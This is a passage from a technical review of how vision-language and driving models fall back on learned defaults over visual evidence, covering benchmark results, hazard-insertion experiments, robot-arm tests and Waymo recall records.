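Editing artefacts matter more when the evidence comes from inside a model. Vo and colleagues trained a probe to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the output of one small model's image encoder. The probe was right 95.3% of the time, while the complete model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrode what the encoder had detected. But if only the five-legged pictures were edited, the probe could have learned to recognise traces of editing. The complete model also scored only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so poor counting probably contributed to its errors.

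### Knowledge that may come from text

A model could have learned from text alone that dogs have four legs or that the American flag has 13 stripes, so these tests give less direct evidence about the effect of image statistics than the experiments on height and distance do.

Experiments that vary the subject's name only partly settle whether the default comes from language. Writing the name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe, lowered accuracy on VLMBias by 4.5 points, so words can strengthen the default. In CounterCount, changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge does not come from language alone. Their result shows that recognising the parrot in the picture is enough to trigger the default, but a model could recognise the bird by sight and then recall a fact it learned from text.

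Training with pictures can weaken these defaults. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. Gains on the other altered objects were smaller and less consistent, so the models had mostly learned that animals can have unusual numbers of legs.

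## Driving and robot models in edited and unusual scenes

Most of the time, a driver should just keep going, and driving data reflect this. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined DriveLM, a set of questions about images from a car's cameras. It found that "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about what the car itself will do next. A model could get most of these questions right by always giving that answer, without using the images.

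### Driving questions with damaged or missing pictures

To stop one answer from dominating, Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions and built a benchmark called DriveBench, with 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: one with clear images, 15 with simulated problems such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and one with completely black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100.

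GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do scored 75.8 with clear pictures and 73.2 with black ones. Xie and colleagues report that scores without pictures were close to those with clear pictures across tasks and models, but this holds for only some of the models. On questions about what other road users would do next, Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 49.4 to 5.6. The multiple-choice questions vary as much (percentage correct, clear pictures first):

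| | How an object is moving | The car's own next move |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 25 |
| People, clear pictures only | 93.3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 / 59.5 | 25.5 / 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 / 50.0 | 32.5 / 33.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 / 17.5 | 26.5 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 / 23.5 | 23.0 / 36.5 |

GPT-4o judged an object's movement as well with black pictures as with clear ones. The questions state which camera shows the object and where it is in the image, so a model can guess, for example, that a car straight ahead is probably driving ahead. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B did far worse with black pictures, so the clear pictures had been helping them. When asked about the next move of the car carrying the cameras, most of these models scored close to 25% even with clear pictures, so an unchanged score on that task shows only that they could not do it.

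Simulated damage to the images barely affected most models but clearly affected people. On questions about the car's next move, people's score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. The models seldom acknowledged the damage unless the question mentioned it. When the question did mention it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points for snow and 13 for darkness, and some models replied that the image did not allow an answer. Mentioning snow in a question about a clear image would show how much of this change comes from the mention alone.

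LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest case of a default. Its two versions correctly identified the kind of weather damage 62% and 70% of the time when asked directly, but when the question was about driving, the model answered "going ahead" whatever the damage. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe that generation.

### Hazards on Bangladeshi roads

Frequent answers also make the results of a newer test hard to interpret. Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, labelled 500 road images from Bangladesh, a region that driving data seldom cover, with scenes such as rickshaws in dense traffic, roadside markets and flooded streets. Three small open models judged whether each image contained a major hazard and were right 88.0% to 89.2% of the time, but always answering "yes" would score 89.0%.

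The models did much worse on the details. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named rickshaws as the main hazard in 426 images, although they were the main hazard in only 205. Its score of 38.2% was the best of the three, but always answering "rickshaw" would have scored 41.0%. InternVL3-8B rated severity most accurately, at 61.2%, yet it missed all 58 high-severity hazards. Most of the hazards were latent, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a bus, but MiniCPM-V-4.6 never classified a hazard as latent.

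The benchmark has no matching images from outside Bangladesh, so these errors do not show that the models default to Western roads. The same models might do as badly on images from Boston. The bias toward rickshaws may even come from the prompt, which described the images as showing mixed traffic in Bangladesh.

### A hazard in the car's path

A vision-language-action model for driving outputs a plan, usually a series of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Researchers can therefore add a hazard to a road scene and check whether the plan changes.

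In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add hazards to 3,181 real scenes. Between 78% and 92% of the plans from seven driving models entered the hazard region. The hazards include collapsed road surfaces, which should expose any tendency to keep driving by default. On road-surface hazards, four of the models scored between 8 and 21 out of 100 for keeping a safe distance, about as badly as on other hazards. After the edits, the plans moved by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, but the study had no harmless edit for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this was a reaction to the hazard.

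Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, measured the reaction more directly. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, and 1,045 from a collection released by NVIDIA. In each scene they inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. They placed it where the real car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. The object also appeared in the earlier frames and in up to four camera views, with a soft shadow where it touched the ground. They left all other pixels unchanged.

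Each model made one plan for the original scene, $y^{O}$, and one for the edited scene, $y^{E}$. The team then scored both plans as if the object were there. If $P$ is the share of plans that avoid a collision for which the car would be at fault and, where a map is available, stay on the road, the reaction is

$$\Delta P = P(y^{E}) - P(y^{O}).$$

A model therefore gets no credit for a slow or curving plan that would have missed the object anyway. The six models were four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which build on a video generator instead of a language model. The table shows $\Delta P$ in percentage points when the object was two seconds away:

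| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NAVSIM scenes* | | | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM (world-action) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM (world-action) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| *NVIDIA scenes* | | | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
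| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

The lowest rate of unsafe plans was 62%, for Alpamayo 1.5 facing a standing pedestrian. Many of the other models' plans hardly changed. In 34.9% of AutoVLA's pairs, the plans with and without a crossing pedestrian were less than 5 centimetres apart on average.

A lack of stopping distance explains little of this. At 20 km/h, a car two seconds from an object is about 11 metres away, and gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² would stop it a metre short. Some collisions were unavoidable when the object was only half a second away, but leaving these out changed the results by at most 0.2 points.

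The test scores a single plan, so a model cannot make up for a late reaction. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) let Alpamayo 1.5 replan repeatedly in a simulator built from real recordings. Adding a stationary car 40 metres ahead raised frontal collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. At the points where the model failed to stop, braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough.

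Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made the opposite edit, removing pedestrians from real images. They tested six models on 246 scenes from Singapore. In 787 combinations of model, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person later was. The pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of these combinations (1.9%). For every model, darkening the image moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did.

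The 1.9% figure should be interpreted with some caution. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so the team told the models it was travelling at 4 or 8 metres per second. For models that receive several frames, the stated speed contradicted the images.

The team also compared Boston, where people drive on the right, with Singapore, where they drive on the left. The models ranked in the same order in both cities by how far they planned to drive, but their results for sensitivity to hazards did not hold across the two. All six models showed little sensitivity to begin with, scoring between 0.00 and 0.10 on a scale where human drivers scored 0.57.

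### Naming a hazard and avoiding it

The Alpamayo models write brief reasoning before they plan a path. Theodoridis and colleagues found that in most of the NVIDIA scenes with an inserted pedestrian, this reasoning mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of the plans still led to a collision.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, scored the text and the path separately. They took 66 German road scenes and had Gemini 3.1 Pro paint in hazards such as fires, vehicles driving the wrong way and falling cyclists. Gemini then judged whether the reasoning responded appropriately, whether the path did, and whether the two fitted together. The table compares Alpamayo 1.5 with three versions of the team's own model:

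| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both, and they fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained to reason like an expert | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for consistent reasoning and paths | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

Either the planned path or the written reasoning can respond to a scene without the other. The path of the model trained for consistency responded in about 21 scenes, but its reasoning also responded and fit the path in only about five of them. In one scene with a fallen cyclist, the model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Training for consistency gained about two scenes over Alpamayo 1.5, too few to establish an improvement.

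Alpamayo 1.5 usually mentioned the pedestrians in the NVIDIA scenes but responded in words to only one in six of the painted hazards. The two tests used different scoring and editing methods. One possible explanation is that pedestrians are a familiar sight, even when they are in the way, while a fire on the road is rare in any driving data.

The structure of these models allows words and path to come apart. If $o$ is what the model observes, $z$ the reasoning it writes and $a$ the path, then

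$$P(a, z \mid o) = P(z \mid o) \times P(a \mid z, o).$$

The path depends on the reasoning and also directly on the observation, which includes the car's own recent motion. The formula allows the reasoning to have little influence. Training to imitate human drivers rewards whatever predicts their paths, and on an ordinary road the car's recent speed predicts the next few seconds well. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained without pictures or without written reasoning could still plan well.

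Theodoridis and colleagues replaced the Alpamayo models' reasoning to test its influence on their plans. When the inserted object was visible, the plans were safer with the reasoning written for the edited scene than with the reasoning written for the original. Whether the object was visible made more difference than whether the reasoning mentioned it. Replacing the reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

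### Why a model fails to react

A model may fail to react to a hazard because it mistakes it for something more common, which is a perceptual default. It may also detect the hazard but follow a habit learned from recorded driving. Or the edited object may look so odd that the model does not treat it as real.

Editing artefacts are a serious possibility, since the depth network MonoDepth missed a pasted fridge and dog until researchers painted shadows under them. Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on their edited images, and it found 99.3% of the inserted objects. But a driving model might still miss an object that a detector finds, so the team also used 308 unedited images with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead. They changed only the speed reported to the model, so that its own car was on course to hit the vehicle.

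They tested the three models that see a single frame, because these models have no earlier frames that the false speed could contradict. None produced a safe plan when the collision was a second or less away. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. Since the pictures were real, editing artefacts cannot explain these failures.

Cercola and colleagues controlled for artefacts in another way, by using cars that were already in the recordings and changing only whether each one stopped or drove on. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes that required braking, and it never hit the car that drove on. The simulator still generated these images, so this control is weaker than one that uses real photographs.

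The best sign of a perceptual default is how the models describe stationary cars. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted one, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 more often wrote that it should keep its distance, as one would behind a moving car. Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and varied its orientation. Only 10.4% of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning texts called for a stop when the vehicle pointed along the lane, compared with 99.0% when it stood across the lane. Both results are consistent with a default assumption that a car pointing along the lane is moving. However, the model receives only 0.3 seconds of video, which gives it little evidence of movement.

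Turning the vehicle lengthened the path by only 0.41 metres. A slightly longer path could be reasonable, because a vehicle standing across the lane takes up less of the lane's length, but the path did not follow the new calls to stop. This suggests that the model's actions also reflect a habit.

Changing one input at a time gives better evidence of that habit. On 120 recorded clips, Cercola and colleagues removed the record of the car's own motion, then restored it and blacked out the cameras. Removing the motion record shifted the plan forwards or backwards about ten times as much as blacking out the cameras did. The camera images mattered much more for steering. The result held for work zones, crowds of pedestrians and other unusual events.

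The habit could still be a response to missing information, so the team trained a probe to check whether the model's visual vectors contained information about obstacles. The probe distinguished scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical empty ones almost perfectly. But in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model produced plans that hit it. In many of these plans, the car braked too late.

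The remaining possibility was that the model could not produce a braking path. Cercola and colleagues ruled this out by steering the path generator with the obstacle's exact position, without changing the model's weights. The share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining failures were at 8 metres, too close to stop. In the 24 scenes with a stopped car, no plans hit it.

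The models usually described pedestrians correctly, so the evidence there favours a habit in the actions. A perceptual default remains possible for stationary cars, because the probe showed that the model had encoded an obstacle but not that it had encoded the obstacle as stationary. When the team later trained similar probes on the simulated recordings, the probes separated vehicles from empty road more easily than they separated stopped vehicles from moving ones.

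### Adding emergency braking to the training data

Recorded driving contains few examples of the behaviour these models lack. In nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. Human drivers usually avoid that situation.

More training on ordinary driving may even weaken the reaction. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive after each of its three training stages, at speeds below 20 km/h. Its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while its reaction to a stationary car two seconds away fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The part of the model that outputs the path also changed after the first stage, which may account for some of the drop from 10.4 to 4.9.

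The team then tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake, starting from the version after the second stage. Rewarding safe plans would not have worked, because the model almost never produced one. Even with 32 attempts per scene, only 1.3% of 300 trial scenes would have led training to reinforce a safe plan. The team therefore wrote the correct plans itself. Each followed the original path but braked steadily at

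$$a = \min\!\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\,\Delta s},\; 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right),$$

where $v_0$ is the car's speed and $\Delta s$ the distance to a point one metre before the object. The limit of 8 m/s² is a common estimate of the hardest braking possible on a dry road.

The training set had 11,742 scenes with an object in the car's path and another 11,742 with the same objects placed outside it. The team included the harmless scenes so that the model wouldn't learn to brake at any sign of editing. In each of three passes through the data, the team added 11,742 ordinary scenes. Training changed only the part of the model that outputs the path.

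| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars: reaction in points | 0.5 | 41.4 |
| Inserted animals, absent from training: reaction in points | 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Real stationary vehicles: safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving: score out of 100 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The image-processing part of the model stayed the same, so it must already have encoded much of what the model needed to know about the path ahead. The results for animals and real vehicles show that the model learned more than just to brake for particular edited objects. But almost half of its plans for real vehicles were still unsafe, and the experiment covers only one model and one kind of emergency.

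Another approach is to collect recordings in which something unusual forces the driver to act. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, selected 20,000 such clips, about 105 hours, from four US cities. Each clip had to show both something unusual and a resulting change in the car's behaviour, such as braking, yielding, stopping or changing lanes. This requirement counters the dominance of "going straight".

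The team trained one version of its model on ordinary NAVSIM scenes and another on these clips, then tested both on the unusual scenes. The version trained on NAVSIM scored 52.6 out of 100, and the version trained on the clips scored 65.0. Differences in cameras may explain part of the gap. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.5 without any training on the clips, but this score makes it look more dangerous than it is. Before deductions for collisions and leaving the road, half of the score measures similarity to the recorded driver, and Alpamayo did worst on that half. It scored 90.3 on avoiding collisions, compared with 94.9 for the model trained on the clips.

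Adding explanations of the scenes to the training raised that model's score further, from 65.0 to 73.1, although it wrote no reasoning during the test. Learning to explain a scene therefore seems to improve the path the model plans. A version that wrote out its reasoning before planning scored 70.2 and took about eight times as long as a similar model that did not, which scored 70.9.

### Robot arms in rearranged scenes

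Models that control robot arms have a similar problem with learned habits. LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, that models learn from recorded demonstrations. The standard test uses nearly the same objects and layout as those demonstrations.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests robot models by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Success rates above 90% in standard trials could fall to 0% after such changes. Some models still made the usual grasping movement when an unrelated object replaced the target, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish.

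*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Moderate changes to the viewpoint or starting position lowered the models' success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but further tests showed that the models often ignored the instruction.

A robot model can fail after the camera moves even if it uses the picture properly, because a new viewpoint changes how positions in the image translate into movements of the arm. Replacing the target is a better test of whether the model relies on a default, because the camera and the required movements can stay the same while the reason for grasping disappears. A model that grasps anyway is repeating a learned action. This is less surprising than in a driving model, since LIBERO supplies only 50 demonstrations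 of each task and a model can score well on its standard test by memorising them.

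## Incident records of driverless cars

Driverless cars that already carry passengers meet real hazards, so editing artefacts cannot explain their mistakes. But nobody controls the scene, and outsiders rarely learn what the software computed. The best public records are recall reports, in which manufacturers describe the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

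Several recent recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, concern scenes that look almost ordinary but differ in one important way. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They also rely on maps, predictions of what other road users will do, and planning rules. An error in any of these can lead the car to act wrongly.

### Closed freeway lanes

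A closed freeway lane has the same surface and markings as an open one, and traffic often flows normally beside it. The only difference may be a sign or a row of cones. Since nearly every lane a car encounters is open, a system that defaults to the usual case would tend to treat a closed lane as open.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo writes that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

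By 29 June, Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one.

Waymo's cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include those of three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, which the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the last three cars drove into lanes marked with cones only days after another software update meant to keep the cars away from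 closed lanes.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars. The company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

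The April entries come closest to a visual default, because Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. But the software may instead have had too little detail to read the signs, or may never have learned what they meant. The cars' maps also failed as a safeguard. The road crews had planned these closures in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away, and Waymo's remedy included better advance warning of planned work.

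The May entries are harder to interpret, because a car that moves into a coned-off lane to avoid another hazard may have detected the cones. The wording Wilkins quotes for the autumn entries, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, also combines a fault in recognition with a fault in response.

### Hand signals and flooded roads

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerns junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic. The lanes, lights and other cars look much as usual, but the officer's gestures override the lights. In the incident behind the recall, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

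This sounds more like a failure of memory than of sight. While the officer was hidden, no new image could show what the officer had signalled, so the car needed to keep following the earlier instruction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars that might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross. A flooded lane can look like an ordinary wet one, and its depth may be impossible to judge from the surface, but in this case the cars detected the hazard and responded inadequately. Driving models in the edited-hazard tests failed in the same way when they mentioned a pedestrian and still planned a path that would hit the person.

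### Stopped school buses

Drivers may normally pass a bus stopped at the side of the road, but they must wait when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The bus, the street and the passengers can look the same in both cases.

Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because some had slowed or stopped for a school bus and then driven on too soon. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way, or in the way of another priority vehicle, and moved on. On this account, the software had detected the bus but planned the wrong action. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and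 no collisions.

All the cars had new software by 17 November 2025, but some continued to pass school buses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one case. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

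Here the Waymo car did better than a system that assumes the usual case, because it stopped and sent a question to a human assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the agency has not explained why. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents came after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

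Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer, so the fix may still have lowered the rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If, for example, Waymo cars had illegally passed 12 buses in the eight weeks before the fix and 20 in the 50 weeks after it, the rate would have fallen from 1.5 a week to 0.4.

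Counts like these also depend on who sees the incidents. NHTSA opened its first investigation, recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), because of media reports. The bus in the January case carried several cameras, including some on its stop arms that record drivers who fail to wait. Traffic cones have no such cameras, so outsiders may never hear of a car that drives past a row of them and causes no harm.

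### Systems that rely on cameras

Mistakes by a system that relies on cameras alone would be better evidence about vision. Tesla's driver-assistance software relies mainly on cameras, while a human driver supervises. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four crashes in which drivers were using this software and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology that followed 58 incident reports, but it is impossible to tell from the number alone whether the software misread the camera images.

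Glare and fog make a default hard to identify because they weaken the image evidence. If the camera could not show the pedestrian, the problem was missing detail, and the car should have slowed down because visibility was poor.

A more informative case would be a car that drove through a rail crossing in clear daylight with the warning lights flashing in full view. Investigators would still have to find out whether the software missed the lights or detected them and planned badly. A developer with the recording could edit out the lights and check whether the software's description of the crossing changed. The same test would work for the cones in Waymo's recordings.

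### A good average and a rare scene

Waymo's overall safety record points the other way. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in his article on the recalls. An advantage of that size is plausible, since software does not get drunk, tired or distracted. It is also compatible with poor performance in rare scenes, as these invented rates of serious crashes per 100 million miles show:

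| Where the crash happens | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In closed lanes | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Everywhere else | 19.95 | 0.5 |
| Total | 20 | 1 |

The driverless cars in this example have 95% fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers, but ten times as many in closed lanes. Replacing human drivers with them would prevent many crashes but put road workers in more danger. Crash rates also leave out near misses, so the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes did not affect Waymo's crash rate.

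Driving more miles is a slow way to discover such a weakness. If crashes of one kind happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-rm}.$$

The chance of seeing no crashes falls to 5% when $rm$, the expected number of crashes, is about 3. At 0.5 crashes per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one crash in a closed lane. Estimating the rate takes longer. After $k$ crashes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 50% requires about 15 crashes, or 3 billion miles. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, there would be a 95% chance of a first crash within about two years and eight months, and the estimate would take nearly 14 years.

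The software would change in that time. Waymo's school-bus fault first appeared in the August 2025 release, so earlier driving could not have revealed it.

The failures of identical cars are also not independent. The 13 entries that Waymo described in the earlier recall happened on only three days. If the seven cars in May all met the same arrangement of cones, their mistakes provide little more evidence than one car's mistake would. The fleet would then need even more miles than the formula gives.

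Counting the closed lanes that cars encounter would be more useful than counting miles. The 11 autumn entries would mean a failure rate of 1% if Waymo's cars had met 1,100 closed lanes in those weeks, but only 0.01% if they had met 110,000. Testers can create such encounters in a simulator. If a car handled 3,000 varied closures without a mistake, one could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 closures of that sort. The result would apply to real roads only if the simulated closures resembled real ones. Incident records can help by providing layouts that a test designer might not think of, such as a row of cones with gaps wide enough to drive through.

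## Attempts to make models follow the picture

Trying to correct a model's errors can also test what causes them. If a model gives the usual answer because its prior outweighs visual evidence it has encoded, weakening the prior or strengthening the evidence should correct its answers on counterexamples. If the model lost the visual detail or never learned the task, neither change should help much.

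### Rewording the question and adding worked examples

Rewording a question can weaken a prior without changing the picture. Fang and colleagues used a photograph of a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her __". The correct word was "face", but the text alone strongly suggested "nose", with a prior score of 0.998. When the sentence read "holding in front of her __", the score fell to 0.148 and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". Fang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

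Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put worked examples in the prompt instead. Each consisted of a picture, a question and the correct answer. The five tasks were counting animals' legs and identifying colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the directions objects faced and their relative positions. Sixteen examples changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

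| Model and task | Ordinary pictures | Counter examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all tasks | −1.6 | +15.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, all tasks | +2.9 | +27.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, counting legs | −7.0 | +32.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, counting legs | −6.3 | +29.4 |

The models' weights stayed the same, so the models must already have been able to read much of what the counterexamples showed. But the examples may have changed the models' default answers as well as how much they relied on the image. Where possible, half of the examples broke the usual pattern. Several five-legged dogs in a prompt are good evidence that the next dog may have five legs too. A change in default answers would also explain why the models got worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals.

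A second experiment avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues gave no examples but blocked the image tokens that suggested the usual answer, such as those a decoding method labelled "peacock". Accuracy at counting legs rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4-31B. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. These results are good evidence that recognising the animal interfered with the count.

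Worked examples did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task with no usual answer, so they cannot make up for a missing skill. The examples always came from the same task as the question, so it is unknown whether examples of unusual leg counts would help a model report an unexpected traffic light.

### Rewarding correct answers to questions that are hard to guess

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to train a model to guess less. They started with 540 images and their existing questions from 21 public benchmarks, covering text, charts, everyday physics, spatial relations, general visual reasoning and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions for each image. One was a harder version of the original question, one combined several simpler questions about the image, one combined the original with simpler questions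 from a chat, and one was written from the image alone. Because the image stayed the same, any change in a model's score had to come from the question.

Human reviewers corrected 12% to 22% of Gemini's answers to the first three kinds of question and 43% of its answers to the fourth. The table gives the percentage that each of eleven models answered correctly:

| Model | Original | From original and chat | From simpler questions | Made harder | From image alone | Original, no image |
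|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 47.8 | 41.7 | 31.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 58.5 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 35.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9 | 43.7 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 33.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 38.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 8.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
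| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.2 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 45.7 | 34.6 | 29.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 39.8 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 29.1 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 5.2 |

Models scored lower on the new questions, which were written from the image alone, probably because those questions are harder. Singla and colleagues treat the drop as a first sign that models had been relying on text, but guessing from the text can explain little of it. Qwen3.5-9B lost 27.3 points between the original questions and the new ones, while its score without images fell by only 4.8 points, from 8.7% to 3.9%. The paper also reports that open models fall furthest, yet Qwen3.5-9B had the highest score of all on the hardest questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38 points, nearly as many as Phi-4, which lost the most.

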